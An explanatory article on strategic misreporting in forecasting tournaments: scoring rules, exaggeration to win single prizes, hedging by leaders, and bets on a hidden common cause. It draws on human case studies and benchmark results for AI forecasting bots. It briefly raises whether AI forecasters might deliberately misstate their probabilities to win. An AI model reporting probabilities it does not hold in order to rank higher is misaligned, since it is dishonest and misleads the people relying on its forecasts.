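# Strategic hedging and herding when AI systems compete as forecasters

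## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and AI forecasters

Forecasters who compete for prizes, leaderboard places or reputation sometimes do better by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. A forecaster who is behind may exaggerate in the hope of a lucky win, one who is ahead may avoid risk, and an analyst with a reputation to protect may stay close to the consensus. Most of the theory is about people, but since 2024 developers have been entering AI systems in forecasting tournaments, and by late 2026 the best of these forecast about as well as the best humans. This raises the question of whether the same pressures affect AI systems and, if so, how.

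### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked AI systems for the probability, as of 1 July 2026, that the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics published that estimate on 13 August.

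A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many outcomes, because a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability, taking the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more forecasts. Forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless. In the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a program that answered 33% to every one of them would have been calibrated without showing which events were more likely than others.

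A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. A report of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If a forecaster reports 0 for an event that then happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but the logarithmic score is minus infinity.

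A forecaster can score well and still be poorly calibrated. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one point of each other on a 100-point accuracy scale based on the Brier score, but had calibration errors of 0.058 and 0.110 respectively.

The Brier score has a property on which much of forecasting practice relies. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. The loss is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

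p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot change. The second is the expected loss added by misreporting. It is zero only when r = p, so honest reporting is optimal, but small departures from it add very little. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.22 from reporting 0.8, and 0.25 from reporting 0.9.

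The logarithmic score has the same property, since its expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is highest at r = p. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition that a scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report has a higher expected score than any other report. There are infinitely many such rules, because every strictly convex function yields one.

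All of this assumes that the forecaster wants to maximise the expected score. That is reasonable when reward is proportional to the score and the forecaster wants the highest average payment. It can fail when reward depends on rank, on passing a prize threshold or on reputation. Witkowski and colleagues point out that payment in proportion to score is rare outside experimental laboratories. Most organisers rank people. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

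The result can easily fail in a contest over a single question. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and expects the only rival to report 75%. By the forecaster's own estimate, an honest report has a 30% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event does not happen, while a report of 76% wins if the event does happen and so has a 70% chance. The misreport adds only 0.0036 to the expected Brier loss but more than doubles the chance of winning.

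### How an AI system enters a tournament

The organiser of a forecasting tournament publishes questions, each with a rule for deciding the answer, and collects probabilities before a deadline. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser scores the forecasts and ranks the entrants. Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs such tournaments for AI, with a $50,000 tournament every four months and a $1,000 one every two weeks. In spring 2026 it drew 173 bots, which forecast on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Each bot was a developer's program that fetched the question and submitted a forecast through a programming interface. Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their scores relative to other entrants.

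The bot is usually a general-purpose language model with search tools and a controlling program, or "scaffold", around it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes using one as much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive because it does more work. Metaculus enters dozens of simple bots as a baseline. Each searches the news, puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus casts the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and has it state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability.

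More elaborate systems divide the work among several agents. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the same question separately, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found. A supervisor agent then looks for points of disagreement, runs further searches to settle them and produces one probability, which a statistical step adjusts. Search improved the system's average Brier score on ForecastBench, a public benchmark, from 0.123 to 0.114. Wang and colleagues found that search helped all eight models they tried, and that models which read more pages gained more (a rank correlation of 0.83).

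The scaffold seems to matter more than it used to. A Metaculus baseline bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but the best baseline in spring 2026 came 18th. Seven of the top ten bot makers that season were hobbyists.

### AI forecasters against humans in late 2026

Metaculus has the longest direct comparison of bots with professional forecasters. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer, and compares the median of their forecasts with the median of a team of professionals chosen for their track records. On a question that resolves Yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability divided by the professionals' probability. For example, the score is about −20 if the bots' probability is 57% and the professionals' is 70%.

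| Season | Bot team's average score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A p-value of 0.935 means that, if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. This does not prove the teams were equal, and the spring interval, from 99 questions, still included a human lead of nearly five points. Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. In summer, four of the ten finished ahead of every individual bot. In the spring comparison, however, the professionals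 had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had 90 minutes.

ForecastBench has produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In one-sided tests of equal accuracy, the leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

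Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this reading. It objects that a sports database or climate record could settle some of the "market" questions, and that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. The second objection is more serious here, because a system that copies a good consensus can score well while adding very little to it.

Other results are consistent with rough parity on ordinary questions. On 54 questions with a matching contract on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market price on a 100-point scale. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which both bots and humans enter. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies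 involved, likens such results to exhibition matches. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. The experts he consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

The top ten bots in the spring tournament had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them. Luck accounts for a good part of such a ranking, so a slightly different way of reporting forecasts might change who wins.

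### Ways of moving a forecast of 70%

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If only the top score wins anything, the forecaster may exaggerate and report 85%, accepting a worse expected score for a better chance of an exceptional one. If the same forecaster is far ahead and the rivals are all near 50%, reporting 60% gives up some expected accuracy but makes it harder for one surprising outcome to wipe out the lead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) compares this strategic hedging to a sports team slowing down the game when it is in front.

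Forecasters can herd only if they can see or guess the consensus, such as a market price of 50%. Moving towards it can be reasonable, because other people's forecasts contain evidence. If that evidence justifies a move from 70% to 65%, then 65% is the forecaster's new belief. A forecaster who then reports 55% to avoid being wrong alone is herding, and one who reports 80% to stand out is anti-herding.

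Extremizing is an adjustment by which an aggregator tries to recover what a group of forecasters jointly knows. If several forecasters each hold a different part of the evidence and all say 70%, the combined evidence may support something like 80%, and the aggregator may publish that figure instead of the average. Many writers, including Monroe and colleagues, use the same word for exaggeration by a contestant. The arithmetic can look identical, but exaggeration hides the contestant's actual belief.

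Language models' forecasts can also look strategically hedged when no rival or prize influences them. Alur and colleagues found that the models habitually pull their answers towards 50%, often giving something like 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. By the formula above, that adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier loss. They think the habit probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. They correct for it with Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past forecasts that can move probabilities away from 50%. For instance, a version that squares the odds turns 60% into 69%.

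Not every system is too cautious. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics.

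When the evidence supports 70%, a forecast of 60% or 85% is not enough to show why it differs. The 85%, for example, could be strategic exaggeration or plain overconfidence. The cause is harder to identify for a language model, whose "belief" can only mean something like the probability it would give if accuracy were all that counted. Researchers can tell the cases apart by keeping the question and the evidence fixed and changing the reward or the forecaster's place on the leaderboard. The forecast should change if it was strategic and stay roughly the same if it came from habit.

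## Exaggerating forecasts to win a single prize

Most forecasting competitions are variants of a contest in which the organiser adds up each entrant's scores and gives a single prize to the highest total. Because second place wins no more than last place, an entrant may accept a worse expected score for a better chance of coming first.

### Why variance helps

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) considers a contest of 100 questions in which every event has a 50% chance of happening. One entrant reports 0.5 every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25, whatever happens. Another picks 0.4 or 0.6 at random for each question. Each of these forecasts adds 0.16 to the total if it leans the right way and 0.36 if it leans the wrong way, so the expected total is 26, one point worse. But this total varies, with a standard deviation of 1, and about 15% of the time the second entrant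 beats the first by luck.

More generally, an entrant who leans by d on every question has an expected total of 25 + 100d² and a standard deviation of 10d. A small lean therefore raises the expected total very little but still adds a fair amount of spread. The best lean depends on the total needed to win. An entrant who needs 24 does best with a lean of 0.1, which succeeds about 2.8% of the time, while a lean of 0.05 or 0.2 succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. For a total of 21 the best lean is 0.2, but it works only about once in 25,000 contests. Honest reporting always gives a total of 25, so it never reaches either target.

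The same reasoning applies to an entrant who is worse than the opposition. Monroe and colleagues picture two overlapping bell curves, one for each forecaster's total score. The weaker forecaster wins only when both scores fall in the overlap. Exaggerating moves the centre of that forecaster's curve in the wrong direction, but it widens the curve enough to increase the overlap. A losing team takes long shots for a similar reason. A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite incentive.

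### Two forecasters and one question

Monroe and colleagues also solve the smallest possible contest exactly. An event has probability p, which is below 1/2, and one forecaster knows p. The rival doesn't know which outcome is more likely, so it believes the probability is 50%. The better Brier score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The table gives the informed forecaster's chance of winning when p = 0.3.

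| | Rival reports 0.5 | Rival picks 0 or 1 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Informed forecaster reports 0.3 | 70% | 50% |
| Informed forecaster reports 0 | 70% | 60% |

If both are honest, the informed forecaster wins whenever the event does not happen, which is 70% of the time, and the rival wins the other 30%. The rival can raise that to 50%, without any information, by reporting 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against an honest report of 0.3, a report of 0 wins if the event does not happen and a report of 1 wins if it does.

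The informed forecaster's best answer is to report 0. Half the time the rival has also picked 0, and each wins the coin toss with probability 1/2. The other half of the time the rival has picked 1, and the informed forecaster wins if the event does not happen. The chance of winning is therefore

½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = 3/4 − p/2,

which is 0.6 at p = 0.3. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by changing strategy alone. Any report above 0 would give the informed forecaster at most a 50% chance, and any report strictly between 0 and 1 would cut the rival's chance from 40% to 30%.

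An organiser who wanted information learns little from these reports. The informed forecaster reports 0 whether p is 0.01 or 0.49, so the organiser learns only which outcome is more likely from that report, and nothing from the rival's equally confident one.

Adding a second question can reduce a better forecaster's chance of winning with honest reports. Suppose two independent events each have a 40% chance, and the rival reports 0.5 for both, which gives a total Brier score of 0.5 whatever happens. An honest forecaster who reports 0.4 for both scores 0.32 if neither event happens, 0.52 if one does and 0.72 if both do. The expected total, 0.48, is better than the rival's, but the honest forecaster wins only if neither event happens, which is 36% of the time. Reporting 0 on one question and 0.5 on the other raises the chance of winning to 60%, because the forecaster then wins whenever the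 event given 0 doesn't happen.

The rival would not keep reporting 0.5 against an opponent who always took this gamble. Monroe and colleagues find that in equilibrium, when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, the informed forecaster chooses at random between the gamble and reporting 0.5 for both questions, and never reports the honest pair.

### Forecasters who also care about their score

Most forecasters care about more than winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) account for this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, and later work on contests often starts from their model. Two forecasters each report a probability for the same event. Each wants both a payment from a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other, and a parameter sets the relative weight of the two. Witkowski and colleagues note that the bonus may be explicit, like a prize, or implicit.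 Lichtendahl and Winkler work out the best response to an honest rival, then consider a rival who is also competitive. Their main result is that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

A simplified version shows where the exaggeration comes from. Give weight w to winning and 1 − w to the Brier score, and suppose the forecaster thinks the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome. If the event happens, the higher report wins, so a report of r wins with probability r. If it does not happen, the lower report wins, and r wins with probability 1 − r. A forecaster who believes p therefore chooses r to maximise

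w[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)] − (1 − w)(r − p)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r − ½ = (p − ½) / (1 − w),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The competitive forecaster stretches the distance between their belief and 50%. Someone who believes 70% reports 75% if w is 0.2, 90% if w is 0.5, and 100% once w reaches 0.6. Someone who believes exactly 50% has no reason to move.

The assumption about the rival is crude, since real rivals have information and do not spread their reports evenly. It also understates how strong the incentive to exaggerate can be. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believes 70% and expects the rival to report 75% gains by reporting 76% once w is above about 0.9%.

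Exaggeration also misleads anyone who takes the reports at face value. In the simplified version with w = 0.2, events reported at 75% happen 70% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who makes the right adjustment can still be well calibrated. Here, that means multiplying the reported distance from 50% by 1 − w. But w is how much a win is worth to the entrant, which an outsider can rarely know. Once a report reaches 0% or 100%, no adjustment can recover the belief behind it. With w = 0.6, for example, every belief from 70% upwards is reported as 100%.

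### Larger fields

Contests with many entrants reward variance more strongly, because someone in a large field nearly always gets lucky. Aldous's paradox describes how strong this effect can be even when every entrant forecasts honestly.

He simulated a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread from 0.05 to 0.95, and 300 entrants of varying accuracy. He measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap between an entrant's forecasts and the true probabilities, and spaced these errors evenly from 0 for the best entrant to 0.3 for the worst. Each forecast was too high or too low by the entrant's error, at random. As one would expect, a perfect forecaster beat an entrant with an error of 0.1 in 87% of simulated tournaments when only those two were compared. Yet the winner of the whole tournament most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, with an error of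 about 0.1, and the most accurate entrants never won.

The best few entrants make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score, so they have roughly one chance of winning between them. The entrants around 100th place do worse on average, but there are many of them and their forecasts differ from one another's, so some will have erred mostly in the direction that events happened to go.

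The result depends on the best forecasters being extremely good. When Aldous moved the range of errors from 0–0.3 to 0.15–0.45, more accurate entrants became more likely to win, though the very best still won less often than one might guess. He also considers his assumption of independent errors unrealistic, because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. In the Good Judgment Project, the top performers of one year stayed highly accurate in later years, which suggests that their success was not only luck. Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for bots was a better test of skill than Aldous's, since it had fewer entrants and about three times as many questions.

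None of Aldous's entrants misreports on purpose, but an accurate forecaster in the leading pack could get the same benefit by adding errors deliberately. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, tried to measure how much this would help. Their main simulations use continuous questions, which ask for a probability distribution over a number, such as next year's inflation rate. Entrants score higher the more probability density they placed on the true value. One entrant knows the exact distribution each answer is drawn from. With five questions, 30 less accurate rivals and a prize for each of the top three, this perfect forecaster wins a prize only 13.46% of the time when honest, compared with a little under 10% for an average entrant.

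Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%. The best distortion found moved the centre of the distribution by 50 units, when a typical question had a standard deviation of about 20, so it was a bet on a very surprising answer. Distorting two questions raised the figure to 17.3%, this time by changing only the spread. Each estimate comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments and has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gain over honest forecasting is too large to be noise, but the difference between distorting one question and two could be noise. Both figures for distorted forecasts are the best results from a search over many settings, which biases them slightly upward.

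Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did even worse on yes-or-no questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 contests, each with ten questions and 35 entrants, and counted how often each type of forecaster finished in the top five. The most successful were five skilled forecasters who randomly reported 0 or 1 on the question closest to 50%. Then came unskilled forecasters, who sometimes got lucky, and skilled forecasters who exaggerated a little on every question, while skilled and honest forecasters came last.

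Gambling makes the most sense on the question whose probability is closest to 50%. An honest forecast of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25. Reporting 0 or 1 instead brings no penalty half the time and a penalty of 1 the other half. This raises the average penalty by 0.25 but gives an even chance of gaining 0.25 on every honest rival, which is a lot in a contest of ten questions. On a question where the probability is 95%, moving from 0.95 to 1 could gain only 0.0025.

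Exaggerating can also help in longer contests, although the problem is often attributed to short ones. Sempere and Lawsen found that after about ten questions, entrants had much less to gain from distorting a single forecast, but entrants in a longer contest can distort more of them. In a simulation with 100 entrants and 30 continuous questions, the perfect forecaster finished in the top five about 10% of the time. Skilled forecasters who halved the spread of their distributions on five randomly chosen questions did so about 15% of the time. Unskilled forecasters whose central estimates were off did about as well, another example of Aldous's paradox.

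### Bets on a hidden common cause

The questions in these simulations are independent of one another, so extra questions help average out luck. Real questions often depend on the same underlying event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 predicting political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election that November.

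An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each event under each possible election winner and averages the two. If an event has a 90% chance under one president and a 20% chance under the other, and the election is even, the honest forecast is 55%. A forecaster who only wants to rank first should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecaster need not pick the likelier winner. It may be better to pick the candidate under whom the other questions would be easier to predict.

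An extreme case shows how strong the incentive can be. In it, ten entrants forecast 100 events, all of which will happen if one candidate wins an evenly matched election and none of which will happen if the other wins. Nine entrants honestly report 0.5 on every question, and each gets a total Brier score of 25. The tenth gambles by reporting 1 on every question and gets either 0 or 100. The gambler's expected score is 50, twice as bad as everyone else's, but the gambler comes first half the time. If all ten had been honest, they would have tied, and each would have had a 10% chance of winning. Each honest entrant's chance falls to about 5.6% with one gambler in the field, and to zero if a second gambler reports 0 on every question.

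If a hundred questions all depend on one election, the honest entrants will look badly calibrated as well, because the events they put at 50% will all happen or all fail to happen. Those questions provide no more evidence about calibration than a single question would.

The gambler in this example is bolder than necessary. Reporting 0.51 throughout would also win half the time against nine rivals who report exactly 0.5, with a total of 24.01 if the events happen, and would barely worsen the expected score. Competition among gamblers pushes reports all the way to 1, because the boldest of those who guessed right takes the prize.

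Paleka and colleagues also analyze a less extreme version, in which the common cause only shifts the probabilities. A hidden fair coin decides whether each of N later coin flips has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One forecaster always reports 2/3, another always reports 1/3, and a calibrated one always reports 1/2. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly expects −0.64 per flip, the calibrated one −0.69, and the one who guessed wrongly −0.87. The calibrated forecaster does best on average, since a forecaster who commits to either guess expects about −0.75 before the hidden coin is known. But one of the two committed forecasters will probably win any particular contest. With 100 flips, the calibrated forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time, and more flips lower that chance, whereas more independent questions would raise it. A long list of questions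 is therefore not enough protection if most of them depend on the same few events.

It is less clear whether language models make such bets. Paleka and colleagues doubted it in 2025 because the models of the time were not consistent enough to answer a whole set of questions as though one election result were settled. A developer could get round that by writing the assumed result into the prompt. Such a bet can also arise unintentionally if an organiser ranks many models with different biases and one bias happens to match the year's events.

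### What two winners said they did

The best-known example of someone openly forecasting this way comes from basketball. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the US men's college tournament. Entrants give a win probability for every possible pairing of teams and may submit two sets of forecasts. In 2017 the top five won prizes, and Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, came first. He beat more than 440 other entrants, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

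Landgraf described his method in an interview with Kaggle, and the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces part of it. He built one model of the games and, using submissions from earlier years, another of what his rivals were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times. A general-purpose optimiser was slow and gave poor results, so he drew many pairs of candidate submissions from the range that was plausible under his basketball model, and entered the pair that most often placed in the simulated top five. He estimated that the optimised pair had a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% for his honest forecast.

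Those two figures don't cleanly measure what strategy adds, because the first is for one entry and the second is for two, and a second entry helps even without strategy. By his own estimates, an average entrant would have had about a 1% chance, so most of his advantage came from the basketball model. His estimates may also have been too high, because he had trained his model of rivals on 2015 data and more people did well in 2017 than it predicted, although the fifth-place score was close to what he expected. The next year, with only three prizes on offer, he put his chance of winning one at about 4%.

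Monroe and colleagues cite the interview as evidence that winners report more extreme probabilities. The interview is good evidence of strategic reporting, but a search of this kind could just as well have moved some probabilities towards the middle, if few rivals were there.

The winner of a contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran on the events of 2022, with 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions, gave a similar account. Paleka and colleagues report that he said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning. His rule of thumb was to divide the probability that a set of predictions is accurate by the number of competitors nearby. If an outcome has a 70% chance and 20 entrants, including oneself, bet on it, each has a 3.5% chance of being the one who profits. If the alternative has a 30% chance and only three entrants bet on it, each has a 10% chance.

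By this rule, an entrant should stay away from other entrants' forecasts, which means exaggerating if those forecasts are clustered in the middle. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes a single-prize contest to predict the margin by which Biden would win or lose Georgia. A close race was the most likely result, but most entrants would predict one, so predicting a large margin could give an entrant a better chance of finishing first.

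In Alexander (2023), *Who Predicted 2022?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, admits that he, like the winner, did not give his true probabilities, which made his expected score slightly worse. According to the entry form, giving anything else offered no strategic advantage. He called this false, explaining, "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well." He also said he would have been honest if the organiser had asked for honesty, but the organiser had promised the winner eternal glory.

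These accounts show that some skilled forecasters misreport on purpose and still finish at the top, but not that misreporting is why they won. People interview winners, and a strategy that raises variance will produce some big winners even if it is a bad idea for most who try it. Two or three cases also can't show how common the practice is or how far the reports moved from what the forecasters believed.

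Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341 in the 2015 Kaggle basketball contest, advised future entrants to gamble more by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. He said most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this.

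## Hedging by the forecaster who is ahead

Monroe and colleagues found a case in which, even in a long contest, the best forecaster gains by moving every forecast towards those of the rivals. Witkowski and colleagues had already pointed out that entrants may exaggerate on some questions however many there are, but a few distorted forecasts among hundreds would leave the average report close to honest. Many organisers assume that entrants become honest as a contest gets longer, because luck averages out and the best forecaster should be able to win without tricks. Monroe and colleagues call this folklore and trace it partly to Aldous, who wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". That is a little unfair, because Aldous was writing about expected scores and noted elsewhere in the paper that entrants who only want to win should not report truthfully.

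### A ten-question example

Suppose ten independent events each have a 30% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this, and the only rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every event, so the rival's total Brier score is 2.5 whatever happens. The table compares the informed forecaster's total when it honestly reports 0.3 with its total when it hedges by reporting 0.4.

| Events that happen | Probability | Total if reporting 0.3 | Total if reporting 0.4 |
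|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 65% | 2.1 or less | 2.2 or less |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 or more | 15% | 2.9 or more | 2.6 or more |

The honest forecaster wins outright if at most three events occur and ties if four occur, so its chance of winning is about 75%. Hedging turns that tie into a win, which raises the chance to about 85%, even though the expected Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.22 per question.

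In this example, the whole gain comes from breaking the tie at four events, which a report of 0.31 would also have done. In longer contests, moving further toward 0.5 usually helps more. A report below 0.5 beats a constant 0.5 whenever the share of events that happen is less than the midpoint between the two reports. That midpoint is 40% for an honest 0.3 and 45% for a hedged 0.4. With 20 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 83% of the time, a report of 0.4 wins 92% and a report of 0.49 wins 95%.

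These figures are for a rival who always reports 0.5, but a real rival might respond to the hedging. If the rival instead picks 0.4 or 0.6 at random on each of the ten questions, the hedged report wins about 82% of the time and the honest one about 78%, so hedging still helps, but by less. The rival has a reason to pick at random, because doing so raises its chance of beating a hedger from 15% to 18%.

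Hedging can also disappear when both forecasters respond fully to each other. In the two-question contest that Monroe and colleagues solved, with p between 1/3 and 1/2, the informed forecaster's average report in equilibrium is closer to 50% than p is when p is below about 0.35, and slightly farther from 50% when p is above that.

### Why more questions do not restore honesty

The general version has any number of questions and uninformed rivals. Each event's probability is equally likely to be p or 1 − p, where p is below 1/2. One forecaster knows which it is for every event, while the rivals know only that the average is 50%. Swapping "Yes" and "No" where necessary makes every probability equal to p.

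The argument treats the list of outcomes, each 0 or 1, as a point in a space with one dimension per question. Each entrant's list of forecasts is another point in that space. An entrant's total Brier score is the squared distance between the two points, so the entrant whose forecasts lie nearest the outcomes wins. The rivals forecast 0.5 on every question, which puts them at the centre of the space. The informed forecaster can report p on every question or report the value halfway between p and 0.5.

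With p = 0.3, that halfway point is 0.4. If exactly 40% of the events happen, the honest forecaster and the rivals all have an average Brier score of 0.25, while a report of 0.4 scores 0.24, which is better. If fewer than 40% happen, the report of 0.4 still beats the rivals. If more than 40% happen, the honest report loses to the rivals, and the report of 0.4 may also lose to them but scores better than the honest one. Hedging therefore turns some losses or ties into wins and never turns a win into a loss. This holds for any number of questions.

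Theorem 1 extends it to forecasters who are only nearly honest. Monroe and colleagues measure the distance from honesty by the root-mean-square gap between an entrant's reports and beliefs. They prove that if everyone's gap is below a certain limit, the informed forecaster does better by moving to the halfway point. No equilibrium can therefore have everyone that close to honesty. The limit does not shrink as questions are added. It rises towards

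½ − √(h(1 − h)),

where h is the halfway point, (p + ½)/2.

This limit is small, about 0.01 for p = 0.3 and never more than 0.067, so the theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which forecasts are typically two percentage points away from a belief of 30%. The theorem also doesn't give the equilibrium, which is unknown for contests with more than two questions.

The formal conditions also require many questions, more than 39,000 at p = 0.3 and about 900 even when p is close to 0. The paper's own example, with 32 questions and probabilities of 0.9, does not meet them. The numbers are this large because the extended version of the proof by Monroe and colleagues uses a safety margin to show that hedging is strictly better for at least one set of outcomes. Without the margin, the same steps still show that hedging never hurts, for any number of questions.

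A more practical limitation is that the benefit of hedging soon becomes tiny. With 100 questions that each have a 30% probability, and a rival who always reports 0.5, an honest forecaster already wins 98.3% of the time. Reporting 0.4 raises this to 99.9% but also raises the expected total Brier score from 21 to 22. An entrant who cares at all about the score should hedge only if they value a win at more than 60 points.

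The contest also gives a dominant forecaster little reason to be accurate. With 1,000 such questions, the forecaster could report 0.2 on every question, or 0.45, and still win more than 99.9% of the time. A long contest can therefore identify the best forecaster without revealing what that forecaster believes. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough questions, the best forecaster wins with high probability in at least one equilibrium, even if the reports differ greatly from the forecasters' beliefs.

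### When close rivals stay nearly honest

Honesty is a better strategy when two forecasters are closely matched and neither knows who will win. To see why, suppose the difference between their total scores on all questions but one follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The table shows how gaining or losing one more point on the remaining question changes a forecaster's chance of winning.

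| Expected position on the other questions | Gain one point | Lose one point |
|---|---|---|
| Level | +9.9 percentage points | −9.9 percentage points |
| 8 points ahead | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| 8 points behind | +1.7 | −1.1 |

When a forecaster is tied with a rival, gaining a point raises their chance of winning as much as losing one lowers it. They therefore do best by maximising their expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. A forecaster who is ahead has more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one, and so prefers a safer forecast, while one who is behind does better with a riskier forecast.

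Theorem 2 of Monroe and colleagues applies to a forecaster who faces one rival and is unsure of both the outcomes and the rival's reports. The difference in total scores must have a standard deviation of at least 4, and the forecaster's chance of winning must stay roughly between 20% and 80%. Under these conditions, the forecaster will keep every report within a certain distance of the belief behind it. That distance shrinks roughly as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of questions, so it takes 16 times as many questions to halve it.

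The exponent comes from the shape of the curve that links score to the chance of winning. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference in totals. Near the middle, the slope of the curve is proportional to 1/σ, and over the range of one question the curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to 1/σ². A misreport of size d lowers the expected score by d², which reduces the chance of winning by about d²/σ. The bend in the curve can increase that chance by at most an amount proportional to 1/σ², so the misreport can help only if d² is at most proportional to 1/σ. Since σ grows roughly as the square root of m, the largest d that can help shrinks as m^(−1/4).

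This result shows how the bound changes with the number of questions, but organisers can't use it to predict how honest a real contest will be. Monroe and colleagues use very loose constants in the proof. Taken literally, their final inequality gives no guarantee for contests with fewer than about 27 million questions. The reasoning about the curve is more useful in practice than the bound.

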